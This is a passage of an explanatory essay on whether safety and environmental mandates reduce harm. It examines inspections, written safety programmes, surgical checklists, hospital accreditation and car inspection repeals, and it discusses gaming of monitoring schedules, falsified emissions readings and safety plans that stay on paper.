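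Senior Cal/OSHA officials told the researchers that inspectors often only asked whether the employer had the document. An employer could buy a ready-made programme with little or no thought about its own hazards. Some inspectors looked much harder than others. Among those with more than 30 inspections, an inspector at the 90th percentile recorded 0.65 violations of the rule per inspection, compared with 0.22 for one at the 10th percentile.

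Employers also had little reason to worry about getting caught without a written programme. Cal/OSHA inspected 8,000 to 10,000 of the state's more than 700,000 workplaces each year, and the median fine for not having a programme was about $140. Employers facing their first inspection were no more likely to have a written programme in 2005 than a decade earlier.

The researchers found no improvement in California's workplace death rate relative to other states after the rule took effect. As with the national count of truck deaths, a modest effect would be hard to see. They learned more by comparing inspected workplaces according to what the inspector had cited:

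| Citation | Injury record before the inspection | Injury rate after the inspection |
|---|---|---|
| No written programme | Better than at other inspected workplaces | No detectable fall |
| Failure to carry out specific parts of the programme | Worse, especially where the failure was in training or investigating injuries | Down more than 20% over two years |

Workplaces without a programme had better injury records, but they probably weren't safer. Many were small, and small employers tend to report fewer of their injuries. Inspectors also found an average of 5.6 safety violations of all kinds at these workplaces, compared with 2.3 elsewhere.

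The fall of more than 20% is the best evidence that carrying out the programme prevents injuries, but it is weak. It comes from employers' injury logs and is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.07 for inspections that did not follow an accident). The researchers found no effect in reports to the workers' compensation system, though about a quarter of the required reports were missing.

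Even if the fall in injuries was real, better training may not have caused it. Workplaces with training violations had worse injury records before the inspection, so regression to the mean would produce some improvement anyway. Inspections that cited training violations also found about three times as many serious violations as those that did not, so injuries may have fallen because employers fixed dangerous machines and floors.

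Similarly, *The Pennsylvania Certified Safety Committee Program* (2010) found that injuries fell at firms that trained their safety committee members as required. However, so many firms ignored the requirements that the programme had no detectable effect overall.

Len Welsh, a former head of Cal/OSHA, took the RAND results as good news for programmes that employers carry out. But if you "stick it on a shelf, it's not going to do anything for you," Welsh told Insurance Journal (2012). Welsh also warned that more thorough inspections take resources. If inspectors spend twice as long at each workplace, they can visit only half as many, so each visit has to prevent twice as many injuries to achieve the same total.

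Mendeloff and colleagues suggest a compromise that resembles British practice. Inspectors would still look for physical hazards, but if they found an unguarded saw, they would ask the manager how it stayed unguarded despite the safety programme. The employer would then have to fix both the saw and the flaw in the programme. This would take more time than asking to see the written programme, but the benefits might last longer.

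### Planning laws that worked for a while

Planning duties have a better record on pollution. An evaluation of planning laws in 14 states, later published as *Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear, 2007), found that toxic releases fell by roughly 30%.

The effect seems to have lasted only about six years after a state adopted its law. One plausible explanation is that plants found the cheap improvements, such as fixing leaks or replacing a solvent, when they wrote their first plans, and had less to find in later ones. The effect would also disappear if plants in states without such laws made the same improvements a few years later, so its disappearance doesn't mean that pollution went back up.

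Firms may also see more benefit in pollution planning than in safety planning. A plant that wastes less of a chemical has to buy less of it, so it may follow its plan even if nobody checks. Preventing injuries saves money too, but a small employer may go years without a serious injury and never notice the saving.

The self-reported release figures have the same weakness as the injury logs. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, a paper on the same kind of planning, notes that closer monitoring could raise or lower reported releases, depending on how well regulators can verify them. A plant that studies its processes carefully may discover releases it had never counted, and the true fall would then be larger than the reported one.

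### Publicising violations

Inspections may also affect employers that no inspector visits. In 2009 OSHA began issuing press releases about serious violators. According to Safety+Health's *Regulation by Shaming* (2020), it issued them when the fine was at least $40,000 and sent them to local media and trade publications.

Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used the cutoff above which fines get a press release to measure how publicity affects nearby employers. A workplace with a $41,000 fine is probably much like one with a $39,000 fine, but only the first gets a press release. If nearby employers behave differently in the two cases, the publicity is the likely cause.

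After OSHA issued a press release about violations at one workplace, other workplaces complied much better and had fewer injuries. OSHA would have needed 210 more inspections to get the same improvement in compliance. Publicity seems to work because employers fear how their own workers will respond. In an interview with the American Economic Association, Johnson said that weaker unions and the decline of local news might make press releases less effective.

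The figure of 210 inspections is for compliance, and matching the fall in injuries could take a different number. Press releases also cannot replace inspections, because an inspector has to find the violations first. But they cost very little to add, and publicity also seems to have helped clean up poultry plants.

The result also suggests that the California study may underestimate the benefit of inspections. Its control firms were in the same industries and regions as the inspected firms. If their managers heard about the inspections and fixed some hazards, the comparison would miss that benefit.

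### Choosing which workplaces to inspect

OSHA and its state partners inspect fewer than 1% of workplaces, so it matters a lot which ones they choose. OSHA relied on old figures to choose them. In 2008, for example, it used injury rates from 2006. Some of the workplaces it chose had only had one bad year, and others had already fixed the problem.

Johnson and his colleagues used machine learning and data from the federal lottery to test two other ways of choosing which workplaces to inspect. One was to target those where the model predicted the most injuries in the coming years, and the other was to target those where it predicted an inspection would prevent the most. These can be different workplaces, since a dangerous employer may ignore the inspector while a slightly safer one fixes every hazard.

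Johnson and colleagues found that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries with the same number of inspections by choosing the workplaces where an inspection would prevent the most injuries. Choosing the workplaces with the most predicted injuries would have been nearly as effective. In *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning*, published in The Regulatory Review, they estimate that better targeting could have meant up to 16,000 fewer injured workers over a decade, a benefit worth nearly $1 billion.

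These are calculations from past inspections, and OSHA did not try either method. Models built with data from 2001 to 2006 gave similar benefits on the lists for 2007 to 2010, so the gains don't seem to depend on hindsight. But if employers learned that high predicted injuries bring an inspector, and that the predictions rely on their own reports, some might report fewer injuries.

### Why the comparison has no clear winner

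The California evidence favours inspections, because random visits reduced injuries and citations for having no written programme did not detectably reduce them. But the inspections in the lottery study took place after 1991, when inspectors had to check the written programme in almost every visit, so the 9.4% fall in injuries includes any benefit from enforcing that rule.

That benefit was probably a small part of the total. If inspectors cited failures to carry out the programme in 5% of inspections, and injuries fell by 20% in those cases, the citations would account for an average fall of 1% across all inspections. This is a rough calculation, because many of the inspections in the RAND study followed accidents or complaints. It also leaves out employers who weren't cited but improved their programme because the inspector asked about it.

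The answer also depends on whether we count injuries at one workplace or across a whole state. Suppose Cal/OSHA inspects 9,000 different workplaces a year out of 700,000, and each inspection cuts injuries by 9.4% for five years. About 6% of workplaces would have had an inspection in the past five years. If all workplaces had the same number of injuries, the state's total would be only about 0.6% lower.

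A written-programme rule that reduced injuries by 1% at every workplace would prevent more injuries than the 0.6% estimated for inspections. The RAND study could not have detected an effect that small. The 0.6% is probably too low, because inspectors concentrate on dangerous workplaces and may also frighten other employers into complying. The 1% for written programmes is only a guess, and the benefit could be zero.

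A regulator could settle much of this with another lottery, randomly assigning some inspectors to look only for physical hazards and others to look for the same hazards and also question workers about whether the employer carries out its programme. If both groups had the same number of working hours, the results would also show whether the deeper checks were worth making fewer visits.

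## Do safety practices that work for volunteers still work when required?

Much of the evidence for safety practices comes from organisations that chose to try them. For example, trucks whose owners bought logging devices early had fewer crashes, but researchers found no such benefit among small carriers once the devices became compulsory. Lawmakers who want to copy a successful voluntary pilot have to guess how much of its benefit will remain once participation is compulsory.

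Most of the benefit of surgical checklists seems to have disappeared when they were required. Deaths fell by nearly half at the eight hospitals that first tried the checklist, but hardly changed when hospitals across Ontario, Canada, adopted it. The evidence on hospital accreditation is mixed, and New Jersey saw no detectable rise in deaths from mechanical defects after it stopped checking cars for them. These cases are a good reason to expect less benefit from a mandate than from its pilot, but they don't show that requiring a practice makes it less effective, because the pilot may have overstated the benefit.

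### Eight hospitals try a checklist

A surgical safety checklist makes the operating team stop and talk at three points. Before the anaesthetic, a nurse and an anaesthetist confirm the patient's identity, allergies and risk of heavy bleeding. Before the first cut, everyone in the room gives their name and role, and the surgeon tells the others how long the operation should take and how much blood the patient may lose. Before the patient leaves, a nurse confirms that the team has counted the needles and sponges.

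Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, tested a 19-item checklist at eight hospitals in cities as different as Seattle and Ifakara, Tanzania. Of 3,733 patients who had surgery before the hospitals introduced the checklist, 1.5% died in hospital within 30 days, compared with 0.8% of 3,955 patients afterwards. The share with a major complication fell from 11.0% to 7.0%.

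The hospitals had a lot of help. Each had a local researcher in charge and its management's support, and ran the study in no more than four operating rooms. The study's leaders told each hospital where its safety practices fell short, sent a training video and visited. Local researchers taught the staff with lectures, written material or direct guidance.

But the study had no comparison hospitals. Haynes and colleagues argue that it lasted less than a year, which is too short for a general improvement in surgery to cut deaths by so much. That reasonably addresses the worry about slow trends, but not the possibility that staff took more care because they knew they were being studied. Complications fell whether or not a data collector was in the room, which is somewhat reassuring, though staff knew about the study either way.

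The fall in deaths also came mostly from the poorer countries:

| | Deaths before | Deaths after | Complications before | Complications after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four hospitals in high-income countries | 0.9% | 0.6% | 10.3% | 7.1% |
| Four hospitals in low- and middle-income countries | 2.1% | 1.0% | 11.7% | 6.8% |

In the richer countries, the fall in deaths could easily be due to chance (p = 0.18). The published rates imply about 18 deaths before the checklist and 11 after, and the death rate rose at one of the four hospitals. The headline figure that a health minister in Canada or Britain would have read came largely from hospitals unlike their own.

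It is also unclear how the checklist worked. The researchers tracked six safety steps, such as giving antibiotics in the hour before surgery. At one hospital in a poorer country, the share of patients who got antibiotics on time rose from 30% to 96%, which could explain why surgical wound infections fell from 20.5% to 3.6%. But at one hospital in a richer country, complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0% even though staff carried out all six steps for 94% of patients both before and after the checklist was introduced. Perhaps the team conversations helped in ways the six steps don't capture, or perhaps the drop was due to luck or the extra attention. Haynes and colleagues could not measure how often teams held the conversations.

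### Ontario's much smaller change

*WHO Surgical Checklist and Its Practical Application in Plastic Surgery* reports that health authorities in England and Wales told all hospitals there to adopt the checklist by February 2010. That was about a year after the eight-hospital study came out. Ontario required its hospitals to report how often they used the checklist, and they reported using it in nearly every operation.

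Urbach and colleagues (2014) compared about 109,000 Ontario patients from before the checklist was introduced with about 106,000 from afterwards, according to *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*, a review of 13 studies. Deaths fell only slightly, and the drop could have been due to chance.

The Ontario result is good evidence that the checklist did much less than it seemed to do in the pilot, but it does not rule out a smaller benefit. Haynes and colleagues cite studies that put deaths from inpatient surgery in industrialised countries at 0.4% to 0.8%. If 0.7% of Ontario's patients would have died without the checklist, the same proportional fall as in the pilot would have meant about 350 fewer deaths, which a study of this size would have detected. A fall of one-tenth would have meant about 75 fewer deaths, which the study had roughly an even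 chance of detecting.

The Ontario study also compared outcomes before and after the checklist was introduced, so it has the same weakness as the first study. A general improvement in surgical safety would have made the checklist look more effective than it was, so it can't explain the disappointing result. Something that made surgery more dangerous at the same time could explain it, but there is no obvious candidate.

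A popular explanation is that staff ticked the boxes without having the conversation. For example, a nurse can record that everyone introduced themselves while the surgeon is still scrubbing in. Ontario's figures would not show this, because the hospitals reported their own compliance.

If that is what happened, checklists should work better where hospitals train the teams and monitor what they do. *Adherence to the cardiac surgery checklist decreased mortality at a teaching hospital* provides some support for this, finding that better adherence was associated with fewer deaths after surgery at one cardiac teaching hospital. But the study used old records, and teams may be more likely to skip the checklist in an emergency, when patients are more likely to die anyway.

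Training has not reliably reduced deaths either. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies of the checklist, includes an American study by Tillman and colleagues (2013) of a hospital that trained, monitored and coached its teams. Deaths among its 6,935 patients went from 0.9% to 1.0%. Infections after bowel surgery fell from 24.1% to 11.5%, but those after heart surgery rose from 7.4% to 13.9%, possibly by chance. Researchers who test many kinds of surgery separately should expect one or two striking results by luck. A British study of 965 orthopaedic patients, whose surgical teams were taught in groups and with a video, found death rates of 1.9% before and 1.6% after, but it was far too small to detect a change of that size.

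Most of these studies are weak. All 13 in the other review used whichever patients were convenient, and five only compared results before and after. Training and observation probably help, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

### How a good practice can lose its effect

A checklist could be equally good in the pilot and under the mandate and still save far fewer lives. Roughly, for every 1,000 operations,

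deaths prevented = deaths without the checklist × share the checklist can prevent × share of operations where teams properly use it

Here are some invented figures:

| | Pilot | Mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths per 1,000 without the checklist | 15 | 7 |
| Share the checklist can prevent | 30% | 30% |
| Operations with proper use | 90% | 40% |
| Deaths prevented per 1,000 | 4.1 | 0.8 |

The benefit falls by about four-fifths, although the checklist is no worse. Deaths fall by 27% in the pilot and by 12% under the mandate. A study the size of Ontario's would fail to detect a 12% reduction about a third of the time.

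The middle row would probably change too, because a hospital that already gives antibiotics on time gains nothing from a reminder to do so. A lower death rate alone shrinks the number of lives saved but not the percentage reduction in deaths, so people who explain the Ontario result by "lower baseline risk" also need to assume something like hospitals already following the required practices.

The regulator's response should depend on which explanation is right. If teams are checking off items without doing them, the regulator should send someone to watch operations. If hospitals were already doing most of what the list requires, watching them would mostly waste money, and the regulator should find the hospitals that weren't. If the pilot's result was partly due to luck or extra attention, the benefit was never as large as it looked, and extending the pilot didn't reduce it.

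The law may also copy only the easiest part of the pilot. The eight hospitals got a local leader, feedback on their own failings, training and a visit, along with the checklist. A hospital can satisfy a reporting rule with the checklist alone. Ontario's result is therefore a fair test of requiring hospitals to report checklist use, but not of requiring everything the eight hospitals did.

### Do accredited hospitals have fewer deaths?

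Accreditation applies the same idea to a whole hospital. An outside body sets standards, sends surveyors to check whether the hospital meets them, and awards a certificate if it does. Accreditation may be voluntary, or a hospital may need it to get paid.

*The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare*, a 2021 review, found 24 studies of patient outcomes, of which fifteen reported a benefit and five reported none. But the studies that found fewer deaths covered only two schemes, one American and one Danish. Several of these studies compared hospitals by how well they met the standards, so selection could explain much of the difference.

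South Korean studies have a similar problem. *Association between Accreditation and In-Hospital Mortality in Patients with Major Cardiovascular Diseases* found that deaths from heart attack and stroke fell after hospitals gained accreditation, but it only compared deaths before and after. *Comparison of Major Clinical Outcomes between Accredited and Nonaccredited Hospitals* found that heart attack patients were somewhat less likely to die in accredited hospitals, even though they arrived sicker than patients at nonaccredited ones. They did not go home sooner or return less often.

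*Hospital accreditation in Mexico fails to improve the quality of healthcare*, one of the better-designed studies, reports the least encouraging result. It followed hospitals over time alongside a control group and found no significant overall improvement from accreditation. Deaths in hospital rose, though one kind of bloodstream infection became less common. The researchers suggest that accredited hospitals may have started to receive sicker patients, but they are not sure, because deaths from heart attacks also rose. A large benefit from accreditation seems unlikely there, though it would be rash to conclude that accreditation caused the additional deaths.

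In the United States, a hospital can qualify for payment from Medicare, the federal insurance scheme for older people, through either private accreditation or a state inspection. Lam and colleagues (2018) compared patients at the two kinds of hospital and found little difference in deaths. Because every hospital in the study faced one of these outside checks, it doesn't show what would happen without any.

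The choice of accreditor doesn't seem to matter much either. *Hospital Accreditation Type and Patient Safety Outcomes*, a 2026 comparison of two American accreditors, found a significant difference in only one of 24 outcomes, deaths from heart failure. If the accreditors were identical and the outcomes independent, the chance of at least one such difference would still be about 71% (1 − 0.95²⁴).

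Surveyors from the Joint Commission, the largest American hospital accreditor, arrive unannounced. Barnett and colleagues (2017) compared patients admitted during the week of a visit with patients admitted in the weeks around it, and found slightly fewer deaths among those admitted during the visit week. Patients don't choose when they fall ill, so the two groups should be similar, and selection is less of a concern than in the other accreditation studies.

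The result suggests that staff can make a hospital a little safer when they know someone is watching. It is less clear whether accreditation makes the hospital safer for the rest of the year. If a visit led to lasting improvements, deaths should stay lower in the weeks after the surveyors leave, and a comparison that includes those weeks would show a smaller gap. A drop in deaths only during the visit is closer to what Coglianese and Lazer describe, where some firms clean only while an inspector is there.

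### New Jersey stops inspecting cars

Some states required car inspections for decades and then dropped the requirement, which lets us test what happens when a mandate ends. These inspection programs had no pilot for comparison, but it still matters who would act safely without a mandate. Most drivers replace bad brakes because they don't want to crash, so an inspection law can prevent crashes only among drivers who otherwise wouldn't replace them.

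New Jersey ended its mechanical inspections of vehicles in August 2010 to save about $12 million a year. A motorists' representative welcomed the change and told WHYY that inspectors had sometimes failed cars for things unrelated to safety (*New Jersey to phase out vehicle inspections for mechanical defects*). Claims Journal (2014) reported that a newspaper later found vehicle malfunctions accounted for about 2% of crashes each year, the same as before the repeal.

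Hoagland and Woolley (2018), in *It's No Accident*, made a more careful comparison, using records of fatal U.S. crashes from 2000 to 2015. They looked separately at crashes in which mechanical failure played a part, and they counted each car under the state that registered it, since a New Jersey car with bad brakes may crash in Pennsylvania.

No single state made a good comparison. Pennsylvania's rate of deaths from car failure, for example, tended to fall in years when New Jersey's rose. The researchers instead built a "synthetic" New Jersey, an average of states that had kept inspections, weighted to match New Jersey's record before the repeal. For yearly deaths from car failure, the weights were about 41% Massachusetts, 32% Virginia and 26% Rhode Island. If inspections had been saving lives, New Jersey's death rate should have risen above this average after 2010.

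Deaths from car failure did not rise significantly after the repeal compared with the synthetic state. The gap also did not grow over the next five years, though one would expect it to if cars were slowly deteriorating. A difference-in-differences comparison with neighbouring states gave similar results. Using one set of neighbours suggested that repeal had reduced deaths, but Hoagland and Woolley attributed this to a poor control group, since the result vanished when they added or removed states.

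The study probably can't rule out a small benefit, because fatal crashes from mechanical failure are rare and the data leave out crashes that only injured people. To check whether chance could explain New Jersey's result, the researchers repeated the analysis for 15 other states, pretending each had repealed its law. With only 16 states, even the most extreme result would have had a 1 in 16 chance of arising by luck, which is not quite significant at the usual 5% level, but New Jersey's result was nowhere near the most extreme.

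New Jersey also kept its emissions tests, and police could still ticket drivers for bald tyres. Ending the emissions tests and the ticketing as well might have had a different effect.

Peck and colleagues (2015) reached the opposite conclusion, using data on road deaths in Pennsylvania to argue that inspections save lives. Hoagland and Woolley object that Pennsylvania did not change its inspection rules during the study, so there was nothing to compare. Evidence that defective cars are more dangerous does not establish that inspections remove enough defects to save lives.

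Several studies from the 1980s also found that inspections worked, and they may have been right at the time. Keeler (1994) suggested that inspections saved lives until the late 1970s but not after that, probably because cars had become more reliable. If so, a mandate can lose its effect because the hazard shrinks, even if no one cheats. Drivers still pay for the inspections, and one estimate cited by Hoagland and Woolley puts the cost at about $24 to $55 per vehicle, or $260 million to $600 million for every 11 million vehicles.

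### Texas's first year without inspections

Texas stopped requiring safety inspections for private cars on January 1, 2025. According to *Most Austin-area drivers will still need a vehicle inspection* (Bernier, 2025), drivers in 17 counties still need an emissions test.

Road deaths in Texas then fell by 9.4%, from 4,159 in 2024 to 3,769 in 2025, according to the Texas Department of Transportation's (TxDOT) *Texas Motor Vehicle Traffic Crash Facts Calendar Year 2025*. This is not evidence that repeal was safe. TxDOT's *Crash Contributing Factors 2025* (2026) lists 46 fatal crashes involving defective or worn tyres and six involving defective brakes. Even if repeal had caused a third of those, about 17 crashes, the effect would be too small to notice in a fall of 390 deaths.

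The counts of defects are more useful. Police recorded these numbers of crashes in rural areas, where TxDOT also has figures for 2023 and TxDOT for 2024:

| Defect | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brakes | 781 | 821 | 750 |
| Tyres | 2,092 | 2,078 | 2,005 |
| Steering | 471 | 512 | 513 |

The counts show no sign of a jump, although Texans drove 1.8% more miles in 2025. But it is too early to expect one. A car that passed in December 2024 would not have been due again until December 2025. If due dates were spread evenly over the year, on average only about half of the cars on the road in 2025 had already missed an inspection, most of them by a few months. Tyres and brakes take longer than that to wear out. The counts also depend on what police officers notice at the roadside, and they include trucks and cars from other states.

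Researchers will soon have more changes to study. West Virginia moved from yearly inspections to one every two years in 2024, and New Hampshire planned to end its inspections in January 2026, according to Vermont Legislative Research Service's *State Motor Vehicle Safety Inspections and Emissions Testing* (2026). New Jersey legislators introduced a bill in January 2026 to bring safety inspections back (BillTrack50, 2026). If it passes, researchers could check whether deaths from car failure fall in New Jersey, where they did not detectably rise after the state repealed inspections.

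## Why can compliance rise while harm does not fall?

After the logging mandate, small trucking firms broke the hours limits less often, but researchers found no clear fall in crashes. Nor did they find a clear fall in deaths after surgery in Ontario, where hospitals reported using the surgical checklist in nearly every operation. This can happen in at least four ways. Firms may shift effort away from whatever the regulator doesn't measure, behave well only while someone is measuring, or write plans that have little to do with daily work. Or the rule may work as intended but target something that never caused much of the harm.

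The right remedy depends on which explanation is correct. The best-supported explanation is that behaviour changes during measurement, because satellites have let researchers see what happened while the official monitors were off. The idea that plans are written but not carried out is popular but rests mostly on theory. Monitoring does sometimes work. When restaurants began tracking theft by waiters, theft fell and sales rose.

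### Dividing effort between two jobs

If a school pays teachers according to their pupils' test scores, teachers may spend more time on the basic skills tested and less on curiosity and creative thinking. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, generalized this concern in a model of jobs with several tasks. They showed that rewarding one task can do damage even when it is measured with perfect accuracy, because the worker has limited attention.

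Here is a simple version for safety. Suppose a warehouse puts effort x into something the regulator measures, such as testing forklift brakes and signing a log. It puts effort y into something the regulator doesn't measure, such as keeping people on foot away from the forklifts. The total cost of this effort is

cost = ½(x² + y²) + γxy

The squared terms make each extra unit of effort harder than the last. The number γ (gamma), between −1 and 1, measures how the two jobs affect each other. If γ is positive, more effort on one job makes the other harder, perhaps because the same supervisor has to do both.

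The warehouse has its own motive to be safe, worth m for each unit of either kind of effort, since accidents are expensive. The regulator adds a reward b for each unit of x only. (Avoiding a fine counts as a reward.) The warehouse then chooses x and y to maximise

(m + b)x + my − cost

It adds effort to each job until the last unit costs as much as it brings in, which gives two equations:

m + b = x + γy

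m = y + γx

Putting y = m − γx into the first equation and solving gives

x = (m + b − γm) / (1 − γ²)

y = (m − γ(m + b)) / (1 − γ²)

With m = 1 and γ = 0.5, the warehouse responds to the regulator's reward like this:

| Reward for measured effort (b) | Measured effort (x) | Unmeasured effort (y) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 0 |

A reward of 0.5 doubles the effort on brakes (x) and halves the effort on separating people from forklifts (y). The regulator would record a great success. But because x rises by 0.67 and y falls by 0.33, the warehouse becomes more dangerous if a unit of y prevents more than twice as much harm as a unit of x.

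Each extra unit of measured effort x displaces γ units of unmeasured effort y, so the rule backfires only if unmeasured effort matters more than 1/γ times as much as measured effort. If γ were only 0.1, it would have to matter more than ten times as much. The problem is therefore serious only when the two kinds of effort compete strongly or the regulator measures the much less important one.

Doing one job may also make the other easier, which makes γ negative. For example, a supervisor who walks the floor to test brakes may notice a blind corner on the way. With γ = −0.5, the same reward of 0.5 raises x from 2.00 to 2.67 and y from 2.00 to 2.33. Holmstrom and Milgrom find a stronger case for rewarding the measured task when tasks are complementary like this.

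"Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses" (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991) shows that when tasks compete for a worker's effort and an important one can't be measured, the best reward for the measured task may be zero. The paper uses this to explain why home renovation contracts rarely include a bonus for finishing on time, although delays are common and easy to measure. A builder paid for speed would skimp on attention to detail, which the homeowner can't measure. Holmström and Milgrom acknowledge another plausible explanation, that homeowners often change the design halfway through, and the original deadline would then no longer apply.

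Besides weakening the reward, an employer in the model can protect the neglected task by restricting whatever competes with it, or by giving the measured and unmeasured tasks to different people. A warehouse could have one person test brakes and another manage traffic, although both would still draw on the same budget.

To test for divided effort, researchers need data on something the regulator doesn't reward, because data on the measured activity alone can't reveal the problem. If firms are diverting effort, their performance on the unrewarded task should get worse after the rule takes effect, with the largest declines at the firms under the most new pressure. Unsafe driving increased in this pattern after the logging mandate. The numbers in the table are illustrative, since γ is very hard to measure in a real firm.

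### Clean air one day in six

Firms may also comply properly, but only while they are being measured. Air monitoring in the United States unintentionally created a large experiment on this. Many monitors for particulate pollution use filters that someone must change and send to a laboratory. To save money, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) let many sites take readings only one day in six, and it published each year's dates in advance.

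Counties had good reason to check the calendar, because when a county exceeds the national limits, its factories face stricter permits and more frequent inspections, and the local government can lose federal highway funding.

Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite images to estimate pollution around 1,193 of these sites from 2001 to 2013, including on days when the monitors were off. Particulate pollution was 1.6% lower on monitored days, which is about as large as the difference between weekdays and weekends. Pollution did not differ significantly among the five unmonitored days.

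The gap was largest when the stakes for a county were highest. It exceeded 7% after a month when recorded pollution was above the annual standard of 15 micrograms per cubic metre, and disappeared when pollution was far below it.

Weather and traffic don't follow a six-day cycle, so the gap is hard to explain unless someone was gaming the schedule. Zou also looked for the gap where nobody had a reason to do so. He found none around monitors that ran every day, or around more than 800 sites that mostly followed the same calendar but measured pollutants with no legal limit. The EPA closed 490 of the one-day-in-six sites during the period, and the gap disappeared there afterward, although the calendar continued elsewhere.

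After a monitoring site closed, pollution rose on the days it would have been running and hardly changed on the others. Polluters had therefore been cutting back on monitored days without making up for it later. The monitors made the air slightly cleaner, but mainly on the days they were running.

A small gap can still affect enforcement. Suppose a county's air contains 15.8 micrograms on unmonitored days and 7% less, 14.7, on monitored ones. Its true average is 15.6, above the limit of 15, but its official average is 14.7. The annual standard uses a three-year average, so a county would have to maintain a gap of that size for a long time to pass this way. In most places the gap was much smaller.

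It is less clear who was responsible. A factory rarely knows last month's readings, and many factories would have to cut back together to change an area's air quality. Local governments have the readings and bear some of the penalties, so Zou looked at their warnings asking residents to drive less and save energy. Cities were 10% more likely to issue one on a monitored day. The increase amounts to about 100 of the 6,232 warnings in the data, far too few to explain the whole gap, but it suggests that some officials timed warnings to the monitoring schedule. Large gaps were also more common in counties with many makers of wood products, which often run below capacity and so can presumably postpone some work.

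The satellite passes at about 10:30 in the morning and measures all the air between itself and the ground, so the gap at street level could be larger or smaller than 1.6%. But the satellite works the same way every day, so these limits can't explain why pollution dropped every sixth day.

### Readings the polluter controls

The American monitors measured air quality accurately on the days they ran, but when firms operate the equipment themselves, the readings may also be wrong.

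In July 2014 China tightened its limits on sulphur dioxide from coal power plants, whose own monitors reported hourly readings to the government. The limit fell from 400 milligrams per cubic metre to 50 in the most polluted and populous regions and to 200 elsewhere. *Quantifying coal power plant responses to tighter SO2 emissions standards in China* (Karplus, Zhang and Almond, 2018) compared readings from 35 plants with satellite measurements. These plants were far enough from other power plants for a satellite to pick up most of the change in their emissions.

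| New limit | Change in plants' own readings | Change in satellite readings |
|---|---|---|
| 200 mg (less polluted regions) | −28% | −19% |
| 50 mg (most polluted regions) | −40% | No detectable change |

(Karplus and colleagues give these falls in log points, as 32.5%, 20.8% and 51%, which makes large falls look larger than they are in ordinary percentages.)

Where the limit was easier to meet, the plants' reports and the satellite data both showed a real drop in pollution. The satellite also picks up pollution from other sources nearby, so some mismatch is natural, but the two drops were almost identical when the researchers kept only the most isolated plants. In the strict regions, the plants reported a larger cut, but the satellite data showed none.

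One explanation is that some plants falsified their readings or left out the bad ones. In the strict regions, plants often reported much better compliance after a few weeks of missing data, which did not happen elsewhere. Penalties for falsifying data had also been lower than penalties for exceeding the limit, so a plant that couldn't meet the limit could face a smaller penalty by lying, even if it was certain to get caught.

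Plants could also have moved production to dirtier boilers that had no monitor. The readings would then be accurate but miss the pollution that had shifted to those boilers. Karplus and colleagues consider both explanations consistent with their results. They ruled out another, that nearby factories had started polluting more and hidden the power plants' improvement from the satellite.

The evidence suggests manipulation but does not prove it, and the sample is small. The margin of error on the satellite result for the strict regions allows for a real fall of up to about 17%. But if plants had cut emissions by 40%, the satellite should have shown a fall of about 28%, assuming it picked up the same share of the change as it did elsewhere. Cheating was not universal, since plants in the strict regions reported exceeding the new limit about half the time.

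Volkswagen's cheating was more deliberate. The company installed software in its diesel cars that detected an official laboratory test, from clues such as the position of the steering wheel, and turned the pollution controls fully on. In September 2015 the EPA said that in normal driving the cars emitted 10 to 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen said about 11 million cars worldwide had the software. (A later section covers AI systems that recognise tests.)

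The Volkswagen cars had low emissions in the laboratory, so a more precise laboratory instrument would not have helped. Researchers at West Virginia University noticed the problem by fitting portable equipment to the cars and driving them on ordinary roads. The general way to detect this kind of behaviour is to measure the same thing at a time or place the firm doesn't expect, with equipment it doesn't control.

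### Plans that stay on paper

A written plan can fail because nobody uses it, even if no readings are false. The classic explanation is a 1977 article, *Institutionalized Organizations*, in which the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations adopt many formal structures because outsiders expect them to. When those structures would get in the way of the work, the organisation keeps the two apart, which is known as decoupling. The documents satisfy the outsiders while the staff carry on as before. Nobody has to be dishonest for this to happen, and a manager may sincerely believe in the plan.

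The accounting scholar Michael Power argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that auditors often can't check the work itself, so they check the firm's systems for controlling it, and firms then build systems that are easy to audit. For example, an auditor can confirm that a warehouse keeps a risk register and reviews it every month without learning whether workers are less likely to be hit by a forklift.

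Rae and Provan (2019), in *Safety work versus the safety of work*, apply similar ideas to workplace safety. They distinguish "safety work" (activities whose main purpose is to manage safety) from "the safety of work" (the prevention of injuries). Prevention is extremely hard to demonstrate, so evidence of activity takes its place. They argue that safety work is mainly a performance, but that it still has a use, because a company that can't persuade its clients and regulators that it is doing enough may have to stop operating. Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae (2022), in *Writing plans instead of eliminating risks*, point out that some safety documents serve to get work started when a contract would otherwise delay it.

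All of these works are mainly theory, and there is much less direct observation. Provan, Rae and Dekker (2019), in *An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma*, interviewed 12 safety professionals every month for six months, and a researcher spent more than 240 hours watching them work. The professionals often couldn't say what a task was meant to achieve, and the study found an absence of work aimed at reducing risks to workers.

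That result is striking, but it comes from 12 people in middle and senior posts. Supervisors and engineers may have been fixing the hazards while the safety staff ran the system. Two of the three researchers had also proposed the theory, and they sorted their observations into its categories. We can learn from the study what these professionals did all day, but not whether more people got hurt as a result.

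Other evidence is weaker still. Carl Horsley, an intensive care doctor, wrote in HindSight (2017) that his organisation had 2,184 policies, procedures and guidelines. 28% were out of date, and staff had opened nearly 19% of them fewer than five times, even counting visits by the people who wrote them. But this is only one organisation, and a policy for a very rare emergency might reasonably have few readers. RMIT's *Decluttering Safety* notes that construction had 9% of Australia's workers but 23% of its work-related deaths in 2023, despite extensive safety management systems. But construction is dangerous work, and its share of deaths might have been higher without those systems.

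The California inspection data are better evidence because they include injury rates. Those rates did not detectably fall at workplaces that inspectors cited only for lacking a written safety programme. But compliance can reduce harm, as it did when the pollution planning laws reduced toxic releases.

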